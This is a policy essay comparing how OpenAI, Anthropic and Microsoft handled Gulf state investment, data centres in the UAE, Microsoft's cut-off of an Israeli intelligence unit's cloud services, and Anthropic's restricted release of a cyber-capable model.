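The US government could end the difference between these policies by imposing one rule on all AI companies. In its filing, Anthropic warns investors that the government may restrict AI companies' dealings with customers linked to China, which would narrow its market. Anthropic has already chosen to give up much of that business, so such a law would probably cost Microsoft more.

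## OpenAI and Anthropic in the Gulf states

In September 2025, the month it stopped serving Chinese-owned firms, Anthropic took its first investment from Qatar's sovereign wealth fund. OpenAI had already agreed to run a data centre in Abu Dhabi. Both companies wanted the Gulf's money, and OpenAI also wanted its energy and customers. The UAE and Qatar are American partners, so neither company's country list excluded them. But unelected monarchs rule both countries, which is awkward for two companies that say they want democracies to lead in AI.

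### OpenAI's route to Abu Dhabi

OpenAI and G42 announced their first partnership in October 2023, six months before Microsoft invested in G42. G42 would build services on OpenAI's models for banks, energy companies, hospitals and public agencies in the region. It also promised to set aside computing capacity for running the models on Microsoft's cloud. G42 had not yet finished removing its Huawei equipment, and OpenAI announced no conditions like the ones Microsoft later negotiated.

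In 2024 G42 and Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi state fund, set up a technology investor called MGX. Its chairman is Sheikh Tahnoun, who also chairs G42. MGX bought shares in OpenAI that autumn. In January 2025 it became one of the first funders of Stargate, OpenAI's $500 billion plan for data centres in the United States.

OpenAI launched OpenAI for Countries on 7 May 2025 as an extension of Stargate (OpenAI, 2025). It offered governments help building domestic data centres, a version of ChatGPT adapted to their language and culture, and a jointly financed fund for start-ups. In return, partner countries would invest in Stargate. OpenAI wanted ten projects in the first phase but did not name the countries. Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, said the terms would vary and that some countries might want a model for only one purpose, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Launches Global Initiative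 to Spread 'Democratic AI' Infrastructure*.

OpenAI presented the programme as a way to spread "democratic AI". Its examples of what this meant were letting people choose how they use and direct AI, preventing governments from using AI to amass control, and having a free market. None of these requires the partner country to hold elections, so OpenAI could offer democratic AI to a monarchy without contradicting its definition, provided the monarchy did not use it to tighten its control.

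### Stargate UAE

OpenAI announced its first partnership under the programme on 22 May 2025, a week after President Trump visited Abu Dhabi. The other partners were G42, the chipmaker Nvidia, the cloud company Oracle, the network equipment maker Cisco and the Japanese investor SoftBank. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE*, the partners planned a 1-gigawatt (GW) computing cluster, and its first 200 megawatts would start running in 2026. The cluster is part of a larger campus for which the UAE planned 5 GW. According to the partners' joint announcement, G42 would build the cluster, and OpenAI and Oracle would operate it.

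This division of work leaves OpenAI with more control than a sale of weights would, although G42 controls the building and the power supply.

In exchange, the UAE gets computing capacity at home and the use of OpenAI's tools in government, energy, healthcare, education and transport. OpenAI also said the UAE would be the first country to "enable ChatGPT nationwide". It is unclear what this added, because people in the UAE could already use ChatGPT and OpenAI did not say it would become free. The UAE could also sell computing to its neighbours. OpenAI said the site could serve people within 2,000 miles, up to half the world's population. That area includes Iran, which is not on OpenAI's supported-country list.

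The US government was more involved in this deal than in most commercial contracts. OpenAI said it had developed the agreement in close coordination with Washington and thanked Trump for making it possible. Fox Business' *Trump enlists OpenAI to help launch first installment of Stargate Project* credited Trump with recruiting the company. The deal built on an AI partnership that the US and Emirati governments had announced during Trump's visit, and it included Emirati investment in Stargate's American sites. The project also needed export licences for Nvidia's chips.

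OpenAI's 2017 countries plan would have had governments bid against one another. In the Emirati sale, by contrast, the US government helped arrange the deal and gained from it. This makes a conflict with Washington less likely, but it also removes an independent check, because an administration that wants Emirati investment in American data centres has a reason to approve the chip exports.

### OpenAI's security paper

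Five days before the Stargate UAE announcement, OpenAI added a link on its programme page to a short paper, *Our Approach to Security*. The paper sets out three principles, followed by general commitments. The principles are to extend America's lead in AI, build an international coalition around American-made AI, and keep the world's most advanced AI infrastructure in America.

| Subject | OpenAI's commitment | What is missing |
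| --- | --- | --- |
| Weights | Hardware-backed security, cryptographic safeguards and a "zero-trust" design, which checks every request even from inside the network. Protection should grow with the models' abilities | Any rule on which models' weights may leave the United States |
| Staff | Nobody gets access to OpenAI's systems, intellectual property or models without its direct approval. OpenAI will monitor and audit that access | Vetting standards, or a rule about local employees |
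| Chips | Investment in physical and supply-chain security, and contact with US export control officials | Who owns the chips and who counts them |
| Customers | A risk evaluation before each deployment of a new model | Who may use a site, and for what |

OpenAI's paper refers only to "models", not weights, though its safeguards would make little sense for anything other than weights. It has the least detail on customers. Microsoft's contract with G42 reportedly bans surveillance and requires G42 to identify its users, but OpenAI's paper covers neither. OpenAI may have put such terms in its contracts, but it has not published them.

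The last commitment is the strongest. OpenAI says that some advanced models may carry risks, under its Preparedness Framework (the company's policy on dangerous capabilities), that are "incompatible with certain deployment environments". It could therefore sell a model in Texas but withhold it from Abu Dhabi. But this test depends on how dangerous the model is and how secure the site is, so a government that jails its critics could still pass.

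In a June 2025 policy paper, OpenAI (2025) described the programme as its answer to governments that want their own AI industries, at a time when America was competing with China's "autocratic" version of AI. The paper contrasts democratic AI with "authoritarian versions of AI", by which OpenAI mainly means China's. It presents China as a competitor and does not discuss which governments OpenAI would refuse as customers.

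OpenAI has since added "red-line principles" on safety and human rights to its rules for how its models behave. It says these apply to every deployment, including those under OpenAI for Countries, so a government can ask for a ChatGPT that speaks its dialect but not for one without these principles.

In July 2026 OpenAI also published principles for work with armies, intelligence services and police, which it announced in *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026). These come closest to addressing the Gulf. OpenAI acknowledges that some important American partners "may not fit neatly within a democracy-based framework". It says that strategic alignment with the United States may count in a country's favour but should not settle the matter alone. It will also consider how the country is governed, its respect for human rights, the strength of its oversight and the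 risks of the particular use.

On a plain reading, the UAE would score well on alignment and badly on most of the other factors. OpenAI gives no weights for the factors and no minimum score, so it could accept or refuse the UAE under the same text. Its limits on uses are firmer. OpenAI will not support any partner in mass surveillance of a country's own population, or in decisions on arrest or the use of force without proper human judgment. It may also narrow, suspend or end a partnership over persistent conflicts with the principles.

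### The programme in late 2026

In March 2026, before the project's first phase was finished, Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces and damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE. A month later Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate as a target and showed it on a map beside Al Dhafra Air Base, where American aircraft are stationed. *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026) summarises a Reuters report that the UAE now wants several smaller sites instead of one campus covering ten square miles. Planners have discussed putting some of the sites underground, with air defences around them, and housing the most sensitive military computing inside mountains.

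Six unnamed people, including a US official and a Western diplomat, described the revision to Reuters. Reuters could not establish whether the UAE had approved the new plan or how it would affect the cost and timetable.

| Part of the project | Planned capacity | State in autumn 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First phase of Stargate UAE | 200 MW | Almost finished |
| All of Stargate UAE | 1 GW | On paper beyond the first phase |
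| The whole campus | 5 GW | Plan under revision |

The claim that the first phase is nearly ready comes from El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial?*, which quotes an executive at a state-owned AI company saying work "never stopped". He had an obvious interest in sounding confident. Zanon (2026), in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*, is more cautious about progress and notes that the full campus could use as much power as a quarter of the UAE's current demand. The first phase is a fifth of Stargate UAE and 4% of the campus.

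OpenAI's customers in Abu Dhabi did not wait for the rest. On 2 November 2026 Altman signed four agreements there, according to Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi Crown Prince meets OpenAI's Sam Altman* (2026):

- ADNOC, the state oil company, will use GPT models across its operations, with G42's subsidiary Inception42 as a partner.
- The Abu Dhabi government will turn selected regulations into a form that AI can read, so that the models can help officials to assess applications for permits and certificates.
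- Mubadala and Inception42 will use the models to analyse investments.
- Inception42 and OpenAI will spend five years promoting AI in Emirati government, business and education.

The regulations project already has a pilot on food imports. Each assessment cites the rule it is based on, and an official remains responsible for the decision. Infobae's *OpenAI firmó cuatro acuerdos en Abu Dabi mientras busca miles de millones* (2026) reports that the official statement gave no prices for any of the agreements.

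The agreements show that OpenAI's models now run inside the UAE. Khaleej Times reports that ADNOC's service will use "in-country inference infrastructure" (inference means running a trained model to answer requests). The food-import pilot runs on processors in Emirati data centres. Processors need a model's weights to run it, so the weights of at least one GPT model must be in the country, at least while it is running. The press accounts do not name the GPT models, so it is unclear whether OpenAI has sent its newest ones.

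### Amodei's memo

Anthropic had kept further away from the Gulf than OpenAI, but on 20 July 2025 Dario Amodei told employees in a Slack message that the company would seek investment from the UAE and Qatar. WIRED obtained the message and published parts of it the next day.

Amodei acknowledged that taking money from the Gulf states would probably enrich "dictators". He called this "a real downside" and said he was "not thrilled about it", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding*. But he argued that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on.

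Amodei's main reason was cost. He estimated that $100 billion or more in capital was available in the Middle East and thought it would be substantially harder to stay at the frontier without it. Staying there matters to Anthropic because it says a company worried about AI's dangers should be among those building the most capable models. Amodei also thought Anthropic was at a disadvantage against rivals that had already taken money from the region.

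Amodei tried to limit the damage from accepting Gulf investment. A Gulf fund could buy shares if its investment was "narrowly scoped" and "purely financial" (Kurko, 2025, *Anthropic Opens Door to Gulf Investment*), but it should get no leverage over the company. He still opposed large data centres in the region. WIRED reported that he saw them as handing part of AI's supply chain to authoritarian governments, which could use it for military dominance or to put pressure on democracies.

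A fund that holds 1% of Anthropic can receive dividends and sell its shares at a profit, but it cannot seize a model. A government with a data centre full of chips on its territory can seize the chips, and the model weights too if it can get past the protections on them.

The weak point is that investors could gain leverage over Anthropic, as Amodei recognized. He wrote that the implicit promise of investment in future rounds could give a fund "some soft power", and that the largest sums might be hard to get without "agreeing to some of these other things". He would have preferred an industry-wide rule. He said that companies were in a race to the bottom, gaining advantages by getting closer to the Gulf, and that without such a rule Anthropic was "stuck with it as an individual company".

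### Anthropic's Gulf investors

The memo was a smaller reversal than some headlines implied, because Anthropic had gained an Emirati shareholder more than a year earlier. In 2024, the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX was selling its stake of roughly 8% in Anthropic. Anthropic ruled out Saudi buyers, according to a CNBC report repeated by The American Bazaar, and Kurko's article gives national security as the reason. A UAE firm linked to Mubadala bought a large part of the stake, and the money went to FTX's creditors. (Kurko's article gets the sale backwards, saying that Anthropic held a stake in FTX.)

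Anthropic may have refused Saudi money because of its view of the Saudi government in particular. Saudi agents had killed the journalist Jamal Khashoggi in 2018, which made the government's money harder to accept. Anthropic has not published a test that would exclude Saudi Arabia and admit the UAE. Amodei's memo, as reported, named only the UAE and Qatar, so it did not lift the exclusion.

The Qatar Investment Authority (QIA) joined Anthropic's funding rounds of $13 billion in September 2025, $30 billion in February 2026 and $65 billion in May 2026, according to Zawya. QIA (2026) presented the third investment as a sign of long-term commitment. Anthropic named MGX among the significant investors in the May round. The National (2026) reported that MGX said it was excited to "continue" its support for Anthropic's safety research and growth.

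The May round valued Anthropic at $965 billion, including the new money, so its investors together bought about 6.7% of the company. If MGX had supplied a tenth of the round, it would own roughly 0.7% from that purchase, too small a stake to give it much voting power. The limited version of Amodei's line therefore depends little on the size of the stake, but it still rules out real concessions, such as a board seat or a promise to build in Abu Dhabi.

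The financial gain he conceded has been large. Anthropic was valued at $183 billion when QIA first invested. After accounting for the new shares Anthropic sold in the two later rounds, QIA's first stake would have been worth about four times its cost on paper by May 2026.

### Money for authoritarian rulers

Futurism's *So Much for Ethical AI* treats the memo as a sign that Anthropic is abandoning its principles for funding. Amodei had written in 2024 that democracies should set the terms on which powerful AI enters the world, partly to prevent abuses in authoritarian countries. He expected to be accused of hypocrisy and, according to WIRED, answered that a company can consistently want a rule against something and still do it reluctantly if the rule fails.

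This reply is a fair defence of accepting the money, because MGX would have invested its capital elsewhere if Anthropic had refused it, and OpenAI had already accepted some. But Washington has also declined to ban American data centres in the Gulf, so the same reasoning would let Anthropic build one there, which Amodei opposes. To justify treating the two differently, he needs a separate argument that a data centre gives a government a kind of power that shares don't.

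Sherwood News also criticized OpenAI's talk of "democratic rails", noting that Saudi Arabia and the UAE are monarchies with histories of human rights violations. It objected, too, that a country's "sovereign" AI project would effectively need American approval. On a panel reported by Schwartz (2025) in *OpenAI wants to help countries develop their own AI capabilities*, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, described the partnership differently: "We'll provide the engine, and they're going to be providing the steering." G42's chief technology officer, Kiril Evtimov, sounded more modest on the same panel, calling the arrangement "probably as sovereign as it will get".

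Kwon's steering metaphor addresses the complaint about sovereignty but strengthens the one about human rights, because critics fear how an unelected government will use the models. OpenAI's better defence is its ban on mass domestic surveillance, which it published fourteen months after the Stargate UAE announcement. The food-import pilot involves nothing close to mass surveillance, but the five-year agreement covers government use more broadly, and the ban could be as hard to enforce there as the one in Microsoft's contract with G42.

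### Leakage to China

Schwartz reports that American politicians and analysts who favour a hard line on China criticised Stargate UAE. They had the same worry about G42 that Congress had raised in Microsoft's case. David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, called the investment "hugely beneficial for the United States". He also argued that smuggling would be easy to catch because the chips sit in racks that weigh about two tons and an inspector can count them.

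Counting chips works well against theft, but it doesn't show who is using them over the internet or whether someone has copied a model's weights, since neither removes any chips. OpenAI's commitment to approve and monitor everyone with access addresses these dangers more directly, but its value depends on OpenAI running the site itself, as the partners planned for Stargate UAE. The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026) also reports that the UAE promised to cut its AI ties with China. Unlike G42's promises to Microsoft, this one comes from the state, though it covers only AI.

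Anthropic's arrangement seems safer on this point because shareholders do not get model weights. But Microsoft says it uses its chips in the UAE to offer Anthropic's models, so Claude's weights may already be in the kind of place Amodei wanted to avoid.

### A customer that is also a funder

OpenAI was seeking billions of dollars from Emirati state funds when Altman signed the four agreements in November 2026. The Business Times' *OpenAI's Altman travels to UAE to sign energy, investment deals* cites a Bloomberg report that OpenAI was talking to several of these funds, including MGX, about anchoring a $30 billion funding round. Infobae, drawing on Reuters, reports that the round could value OpenAI at more than $1.4 trillion and that the company wanted commitments before Anthropic's stock-market debut, due in mid-November. Altman attended the same week's oil conference, as did executives from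 BP and Eni, although ExxonMobil and Chevron had cancelled their executives' trips over fears of war with Iran.

OpenAI may hesitate to refuse a customer whose relatives and colleagues decide on the company's funding. Suppose, hypothetically, that OpenAI plans to raise $30 billion, and that losing its main Gulf investor would force it to sell the shares at a 5% lower price. It would then have to issue about 5.3% more shares to raise the same amount, which would cost existing shareholders roughly $1.6 billion at the original price. Even if the investor had no vote and made no threat, OpenAI's executives would have a financial reason to grant any favour that cost the company less than that, such as keeping a troublesome agency's account open.

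The soft power Amodei described also applies to Anthropic. Anthropic has less to give, because it has no data centre with MGX's sister company and no announced deal comparable to OpenAI's with Abu Dhabi's government. A stock-market listing should weaken the pressure on either company, since the company can then raise money from thousands of investors instead of one fund. Listed companies still court large investors, but they rarely depend on one of them to pay for the next year's computing.

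Governments can also become dependent on the AI company. In Fortune's *OpenAI's Stargate plans to sell 'democratic AI' to the world*, a critic named Langlais compared the programme to cloud companies giving away credits until customers were "locked". Once Abu Dhabi's offices have rewritten their regulations for OpenAI's system, changing suppliers could be slow and expensive. The rewritten regulations would still be useful to another model, so the degree of lock-in depends on how much of the surrounding software OpenAI supplies.

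### Altman's personal ties

Critics also object to Altman's own ties to the Gulf. In February 2024 The Wall Street Journal reported that he had been seeking money, including from the UAE, for a venture that might need trillions of dollars to expand the world's chip production. Altman had met Sheikh Tahnoun about the venture and has publicly called him a friend.

Tahnoun, a friend of Altman's, oversees the UAE's security, OpenAI's local partner and one of OpenAI's investors. The friendship is not evidence of a bad deal, since a chief executive has to know his investors. But if OpenAI ever had to cut off an Emirati agency for spying on dissidents, Altman would be punishing the government of a friend who could also withhold money from OpenAI. It would be reasonable to have someone else at OpenAI make that decision.

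OpenAI has publicly responded to worries about the Gulf by pointing to its coordination with Washington. This addresses the fear that Altman might work against American interests, since the Commerce Department can refuse to license the chips. It does little for Emirati dissidents, because protecting them is not the main purpose of export licences.

### Whether China would fill the gap

The claim that China would take the business if American companies stayed away is a stronger argument for OpenAI's deal than for Anthropic's, because OpenAI is selling something that China also sells. Anthropic is raising money, and refusing it would most likely benefit OpenAI or another American rival. Amodei's argument was therefore about competitors and the frontier.

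The claim has to be assessed separately for the models and the data centres in OpenAI's deal. China could have supplied the models, since its laboratories give away strong ones. Evtimov said that countries would have to rely on open-source models for some purposes, including embedding AI in government services. The Abu Dhabi government could probably check food imports with a downloaded Chinese model.

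China was much less able than the US to supply the data centre. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 advanced AI chips that year and that most of them would go to customers in China. The planned Abu Dhabi campus would need far more chips than China could spare. The US could therefore have asked for tougher conditions, at least in 2025, without much risk of losing the customer. OpenAI's public commitments don't suggest that it used this advantage to seek concessions on surveillance or customer checks, though the US government obtained promises of its own.

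### Where each company drew its line

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gulf state investment | Accepts it, and invites partner governments to fund Stargate | Accepts it from the UAE and Qatar if it is purely financial. Refused Saudi money in 2024 |
| Data centres in the Gulf | Runs models there and is building Stargate UAE with G42 | Opposed large ones, though Microsoft says it offers Claude from the UAE |
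| Gulf governments as customers | Sells to them | Not a subject of the memo, as reported |
| Stated limit | No mass domestic surveillance, no use of force without proper human judgment, and no new model in a site that fails its review | No leverage for investors |

OpenAI will work with almost any American partner but promises to refuse certain uses of its models. Anthropic instead limits what a government can obtain from the company. It will accept a ruler's money but does not want to give him chips, model weights or influence.

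OpenAI's limit covers the surveillance and use of force that would hurt people most, so it protects more people than Anthropic's if OpenAI can see what its customers do. Where OpenAI cannot see this, it cannot enforce the limit written into its contracts. Anthropic can check its own limit more easily, since it knows whether it has given an investor a board seat or built a data centre. But that limit does not protect people in the UAE, whose government can spend the profits from its Anthropic shares on another company's AI.

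Both companies have deepened their ties to the Gulf. OpenAI went from a partnership on Microsoft's cloud in 2023 to running its own models in Abu Dhabi in 2026. Anthropic gained an Emirati shareholder through a bankruptcy, then took Qatari investment in three consecutive funding rounds. Amodei predicted the pressure to deepen such ties in his memo. Anthropic's planned listing could relieve that pressure, whereas OpenAI will need Emirati power and chips for as long as Stargate UAE lasts.

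## Microsoft cuts off an Israeli military unit, 2025

In September 2025 Microsoft disabled some of the cloud and AI services it sold to Israel's Ministry of Defense, after The Guardian reported that an Israeli intelligence unit was storing Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. Israel is an American ally, and Microsoft did not claim that any US law required the step. It acted under its standard terms of service, four months after saying publicly that it had found no evidence of a breach of those terms.

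### What the military bought

In 2021 Microsoft lost to Amazon and Google in the bidding for Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract to move Israeli government systems to the cloud, but it kept selling to the Israeli defence ministry. In January 2025 +972 Magazine's *Leaked documents expose deep ties between Israeli army and Microsoft* described these sales, using leaked records from the ministry and from Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary. The magazine worked on the story with The Guardian and Local Call, a Hebrew news site.

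Dozens of military units had bought services on Azure, including the air force's Ofek unit, which manages databases of potential airstrike targets. In the first year of the war in Gaza, translation made up about half of the AI services the ministry used in an average month, and OpenAI's GPT-4 about a quarter. OpenAI said it "does not have a partnership with the IDF" (the Israel Defense Forces), which is consistent with the leak, because the army bought GPT-4 from Microsoft. The army began buying it in August 2023, when OpenAI's terms still banned military use. OpenAI dropped that ban in January 2024.

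The military's use of AI grew very fast after Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023. +972 Magazine put it at 64 times the pre-war level by March 2024. *Israel’s use of Microsoft and OpenAI raises questions* (Mednick, Burke and Biesecker, 2025), an Associated Press investigation, put it at nearly 200 times. The two used different baselines, and a large multiple of a small starting amount is not very informative. The AP also reported that the military's data on Microsoft's servers had doubled to more than 13.6 petabytes (13,600 terabytes) by July 2024, which is a more useful measure.

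An Israeli intelligence officer told the AP that the military used Azure to transcribe and translate calls and messages gathered through mass surveillance, and could then check them against its own targeting systems. One officer had seen targeting mistakes caused by wrong machine translations. The military says that someone who knows Arabic is supposed to check translations and that its analysts examine each target independently.

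### The first review

Microsoft employees began protesting publicly. Several interrupted a speech by Mustafa Suleyman, the company's AI chief, a few weeks before Microsoft reported on its first review (Combs, 2025, *Microsoft Gaza accusations*).

In that report, dated 15 May, Microsoft (2025) said it had found "no evidence to date" that anyone had used its technology to target or harm people in Gaza, or that the ministry had broken its terms. Microsoft staff and an unnamed outside firm had interviewed dozens of employees and read documents. The company also disclosed that after 7 October it had given the Israeli government emergency help in finding hostages, approving some requests and refusing others.

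Microsoft acknowledged in the statement that it cannot see software that customers run on their own servers, or the Israeli government cloud that other companies supply. Those gaps were large, since about a third of the purchases in the leaked records were for "air-gapped" systems, which have no connection to the internet. Even on Azure, interviews with Microsoft's staff were unlikely to reveal what an intelligence agency kept in its storage. The finding was therefore weak evidence that the ministry had followed the rules.

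### The stored phone calls

On 6 August 2025 the three outlets published a second investigation, which +972 Magazine titled *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*. It concerned Unit 8200, Israel's rough equivalent of the US National Security Agency. The unit could store the calls of tens of thousands of people it considered suspects on its own servers, but it began using Azure to store the calls of millions of Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. It aimed to keep "a million calls an hour". Lawfare, an American legal site, dates the start of the Azure storage to 2022.

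Three Israeli intelligence sources said the unit had used the archive to plan airstrikes in Gaza. Another officer said that when the army lacked a good enough reason to arrest someone in the West Bank, it looked for one in the archive. Several sources also said the project had saved Israeli lives by preventing attacks.

Leaked Microsoft documents listed 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data stored in the Netherlands, enough for roughly 200 million hours of audio. They do not show how much of that data belonged to Unit 8200 or how much was audio, so the claim about phone calls depends mainly on the reporters' 11 sources at Microsoft and in Israeli intelligence.

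In late 2021 Yossi Sariel, then the unit's commander, met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella. According to the investigation, Nadella called the partnership critical and promised resources. Microsoft said that Nadella attended for ten minutes, that the meeting was about cybersecurity, and that the company had never known of any surveillance of civilians. The IDF said Microsoft had not worked with it on storing or processing data, which is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's statement in May that it sold the ministry cloud services.

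### The second review

On 15 August Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling, assisted by a technical consultancy, to investigate what Microsoft called "additional and precise allegations". Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, later told employees that two principles governed the work: the company does not provide technology for mass surveillance of civilians, and it does not access customers' content in this type of investigation (Smith (2025), in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*).

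The investigators therefore read Microsoft's own records, such as financial statements, emails and internal messages. They found evidence that supported "elements" of The Guardian's reporting, including the ministry's use of AI services and of storage in the Netherlands.

Neither finding establishes what was in the files. A billing record shows how much data a customer stores and in which country, but not whether the data consists of phone calls or payroll records. The records did confirm details that the reporters had published, which made the rest of their account more credible. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, published in June 2026, says the company also gave the ministry an opportunity to show that its use complied with the terms. Microsoft has not published any reply from the ministry.

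Smith thanked The Guardian because its sources had "information we could not access in light of our customer privacy commitments".

### What Microsoft switched off

Smith announced the decision on 25 September 2025. The table sets out its scope, as far as Microsoft has disclosed it.

| | Scope of the decision |
| --- | --- |
| Customer | A unit within the Ministry of Defense, which Microsoft did not name and the press identified as Unit 8200 |
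| Switched off | Specified subscriptions, including particular cloud storage and AI services |
| Still on sale to the ministry | Software, professional services, and Azure cloud and AI services, including translation |
| Still provided to the Israeli government | Protection against cyberattacks |
| Not disclosed | How many subscriptions Microsoft disabled and which AI models they included |

According to an AP report carried by SecurityWeek, the Israeli military controlled hundreds of other Azure subscriptions, and Microsoft would not explain how it would keep the surveillance from moving to one of them.

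The archive may have been moved before the cut-off. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* (2026) cites Guardian reports that the data appeared to leave the country after the August investigation and that Unit 8200 planned to transfer it to Amazon's cloud.

### What Microsoft's own staff could have known

Microsoft did not read the files because of customer privacy, but that does not fully explain why its headquarters learned about them from a newspaper. According to +972 Magazine, Microsoft engineers, some of whom had served in Unit 8200, worked with the unit daily from early 2022 to build it a segregated area on Azure. One intelligence source said it was easy to figure out what the files were, because the unit had told executives of Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary that it had run out of space and that the files were audio.

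If that is right, someone at Microsoft could have raised the alarm without opening any files. Microsoft's denial could also be true, if staff in the Israeli office did not pass on what they knew.

Microsoft seems to have suspected this. In May 2026 the Israeli business daily Globes reported that the company had investigated whether its Israeli office was open enough with headquarters about the ministry's work. According to JNS's *Microsoft said to probe Israel office’s defense ties*, the head of Microsoft Israel, Alon Haimovich, was leaving, several managers in the division that handles government customers had left, and Microsoft's French office had taken over. Microsoft declined to comment on the investigation, and its June summary does not mention the departures.

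In the summary, Microsoft promised to review how it manages security clearances in some countries. This matters because an engineer with an Israeli clearance may not be free to tell a lawyer in the United States what she has seen on a military base. Microsoft also promised stricter checks before it signs national security contracts, periodic reviews of its policies as circumstances change, and better guidance for employees. It had already opened a channel called Trusted Technology Review, through which staff can report misuse anonymously. This is probably the most useful change, since staff can notice things that billing records don't show, but reporting anonymously does not release them from a duty of secrecy.

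### Finding misuse without reading files

Microsoft could also look for warning signs in the data it already holds, such as a sudden rise in storage or heavy use of transcription, but this would produce false alarms. Suppose Microsoft has 1,000 government customers and 10 of them run mass surveillance. An automatic check catches 8 of the 10 and wrongly flags 5% of the rest, about 50 customers. Only about one in seven of the 58 flagged customers would be running mass surveillance, so Microsoft could reasonably question them all but not cut them all off.

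Reporters with sources inside the unit provided the information that such a check lacks. But a company that relies on reporters will mostly catch customers in countries where officials leak and journalists can publish. Two of the three outlets that exposed Unit 8200 work in Israel. A similar report that G42 had broken its surveillance ban in the UAE would be much less likely to appear.

### Staff and shareholders

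A group of current and former employees called No Azure for Apartheid organised many of the protests. In May 2025 an engineer shouted over Nadella's speech at the company's annual conference. By late September, more than a dozen protesters had been fired or arrested, according to the AP. SC Media reported that one of them, Hossam Nasr, called the cut-off "a significant and unprecedented win" but far too limited.

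The protests seem to have helped bring about the first review, which cleared the company. The second review followed a newspaper story based partly on leaked Microsoft documents. Whoever leaked them probably influenced the decision more than the people who interrupted speeches, although the protests made the story harder to ignore. OpenAI's executives had dropped the countries plan after several employees talked about quitting, but a few resignations matter far less to Microsoft, which has more than 200,000 employees. In July 2026 the Israeli news site ynet reported that a Microsoft technician in Italy had resigned over the company's support for Unit 8200 and urged colleagues to act.

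Investors had little formal power either. In July 2025, 60 shareholders asked Microsoft to review how it monitors customers who misuse AI. Together they held $80 million in shares, about 0.002% of a company then worth nearly $4 trillion. IPJC (2026), a faith-based group in Seattle, published a shareholder proposal for 2026 that asks the board to report on whether Microsoft's human rights checks work. The proposal argues that they don't, because The Guardian found misuse that the company's own review in May 2025 missed.

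That criticism is fair, though the proposal overstates the case by claiming Microsoft confirmed that its cloud held mass surveillance data. Microsoft confirmed only elements of the reporting. The proposal also cites a boycott campaign, a complaint under European data protection law, and employees' concerns that US immigration authorities use Microsoft's cloud for surveillance.

### Too little or too much

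Amnesty International welcomed the decision and asked Microsoft to review all its contracts with Israel. In October, Amnesty, Access Now and other groups published a letter asking the company to suspend any business that contributes to grave abuses by the Israeli military and other government bodies (Human Rights Watch's *Microsoft Should Avoid Contributing to Rights Abuses* (2025)). Their best argument is that Microsoft acted on only one kind of harm. In May it had said that its terms prohibit using its cloud and AI "in any manner that inflicts harm on individuals or organizations". Read literally, this rule would stop any army from using Azure to plan an attack. If it forbids only unlawful harm, as Microsoft probably intends, then somebody has to judge whether particular airstrikes were lawful, which is hard for a cloud company that can't see the targeting data. A ban on mass surveillance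 is easier to apply because it covers the collection of the data, whatever the army does with it afterwards.

In Israel, *Microsoft cuts Unit 8200 off its cloud and AI services* (Bet Levi, 2025) called the move unprecedented and asked what it meant for an army that depends on American technology companies. The objection in principle is that a private company overrode an allied, elected government at war based on anonymous sources, when no court had ruled against the customer. After Microsoft's first review, an analyst quoted in *Microsoft says it provided AI to Israeli military for war* (Biesecker, Burke and Mednick, 2025) compared a company setting terms of use for a government to a tank manufacturer telling a country how it may use its tanks.

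The comparison is only partly right. A tank maker hands over the tank, but Microsoft stored the data itself, on servers in the Netherlands, where European law applied. Israel's Justice Ministry warned in 2022 that European laws on human rights in supply chains could lead to orders restricting cloud services to Israel. Microsoft therefore had legal as well as ethical reasons to act. Smith answered the objection by saying that Microsoft "is not a government or a country" and, like any company, decides what it sells and to whom.

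Neither side has shown that the cut-off changed much for Palestinians. An Israeli security official told the AP that it caused "no damage to the operational capabilities" of the IDF. The official had a reason to play down the effect, but the reported move to Amazon also suggests it was small. Amazon and Google had agreed under Nimbus to build data centres in Israel, partly to keep government data out of foreign regulators' reach. By May 2026, some of Israel's defence systems had moved from Microsoft to Amazon and Google. Globes expected the ministry to try to renew its main Microsoft contracts later that year, probably on a smaller scale.

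## Who abroad received Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a frontier model, on 7 April 2026 and chose its customers before selling access, whereas Microsoft cut off Unit 8200 after years of selling to the Israeli military. Anthropic kept the model from the public because it could find software flaws and work out how to exploit them better than all but the most skilled people. The company worried that attackers with the model would break into banks, hospitals and power grids before anyone could fix the flaws.

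A government could use Claude Mythos Preview to repair its own networks or break into another country's. Anthropic therefore had to decide which foreign governments to trust with it, and the US government soon wanted to influence that decision.

### The first fifty organisations

Anthropic called the restricted release Project Glasswing. Its launch announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), lists eleven outside partners, all American: Amazon's cloud business, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, but Anthropic did not name them.

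Members were to use the model for defence, by looking for weaknesses in their own systems and in open-source software. Anthropic expected them to share what they learned with one another where they could. It offered up to $100 million of free use, or about $2 million per organisation if split equally. After that, they would pay $25 for every million tokens the model reads and $125 for every million it writes.

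Members use the model through Anthropic's API or through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, so Anthropic can end their access. Checking that they use it only for defence is harder, because a security team that wants to fix a flaw in Linux sends much the same requests as a spy agency that wants to keep the flaw secret for its own use.

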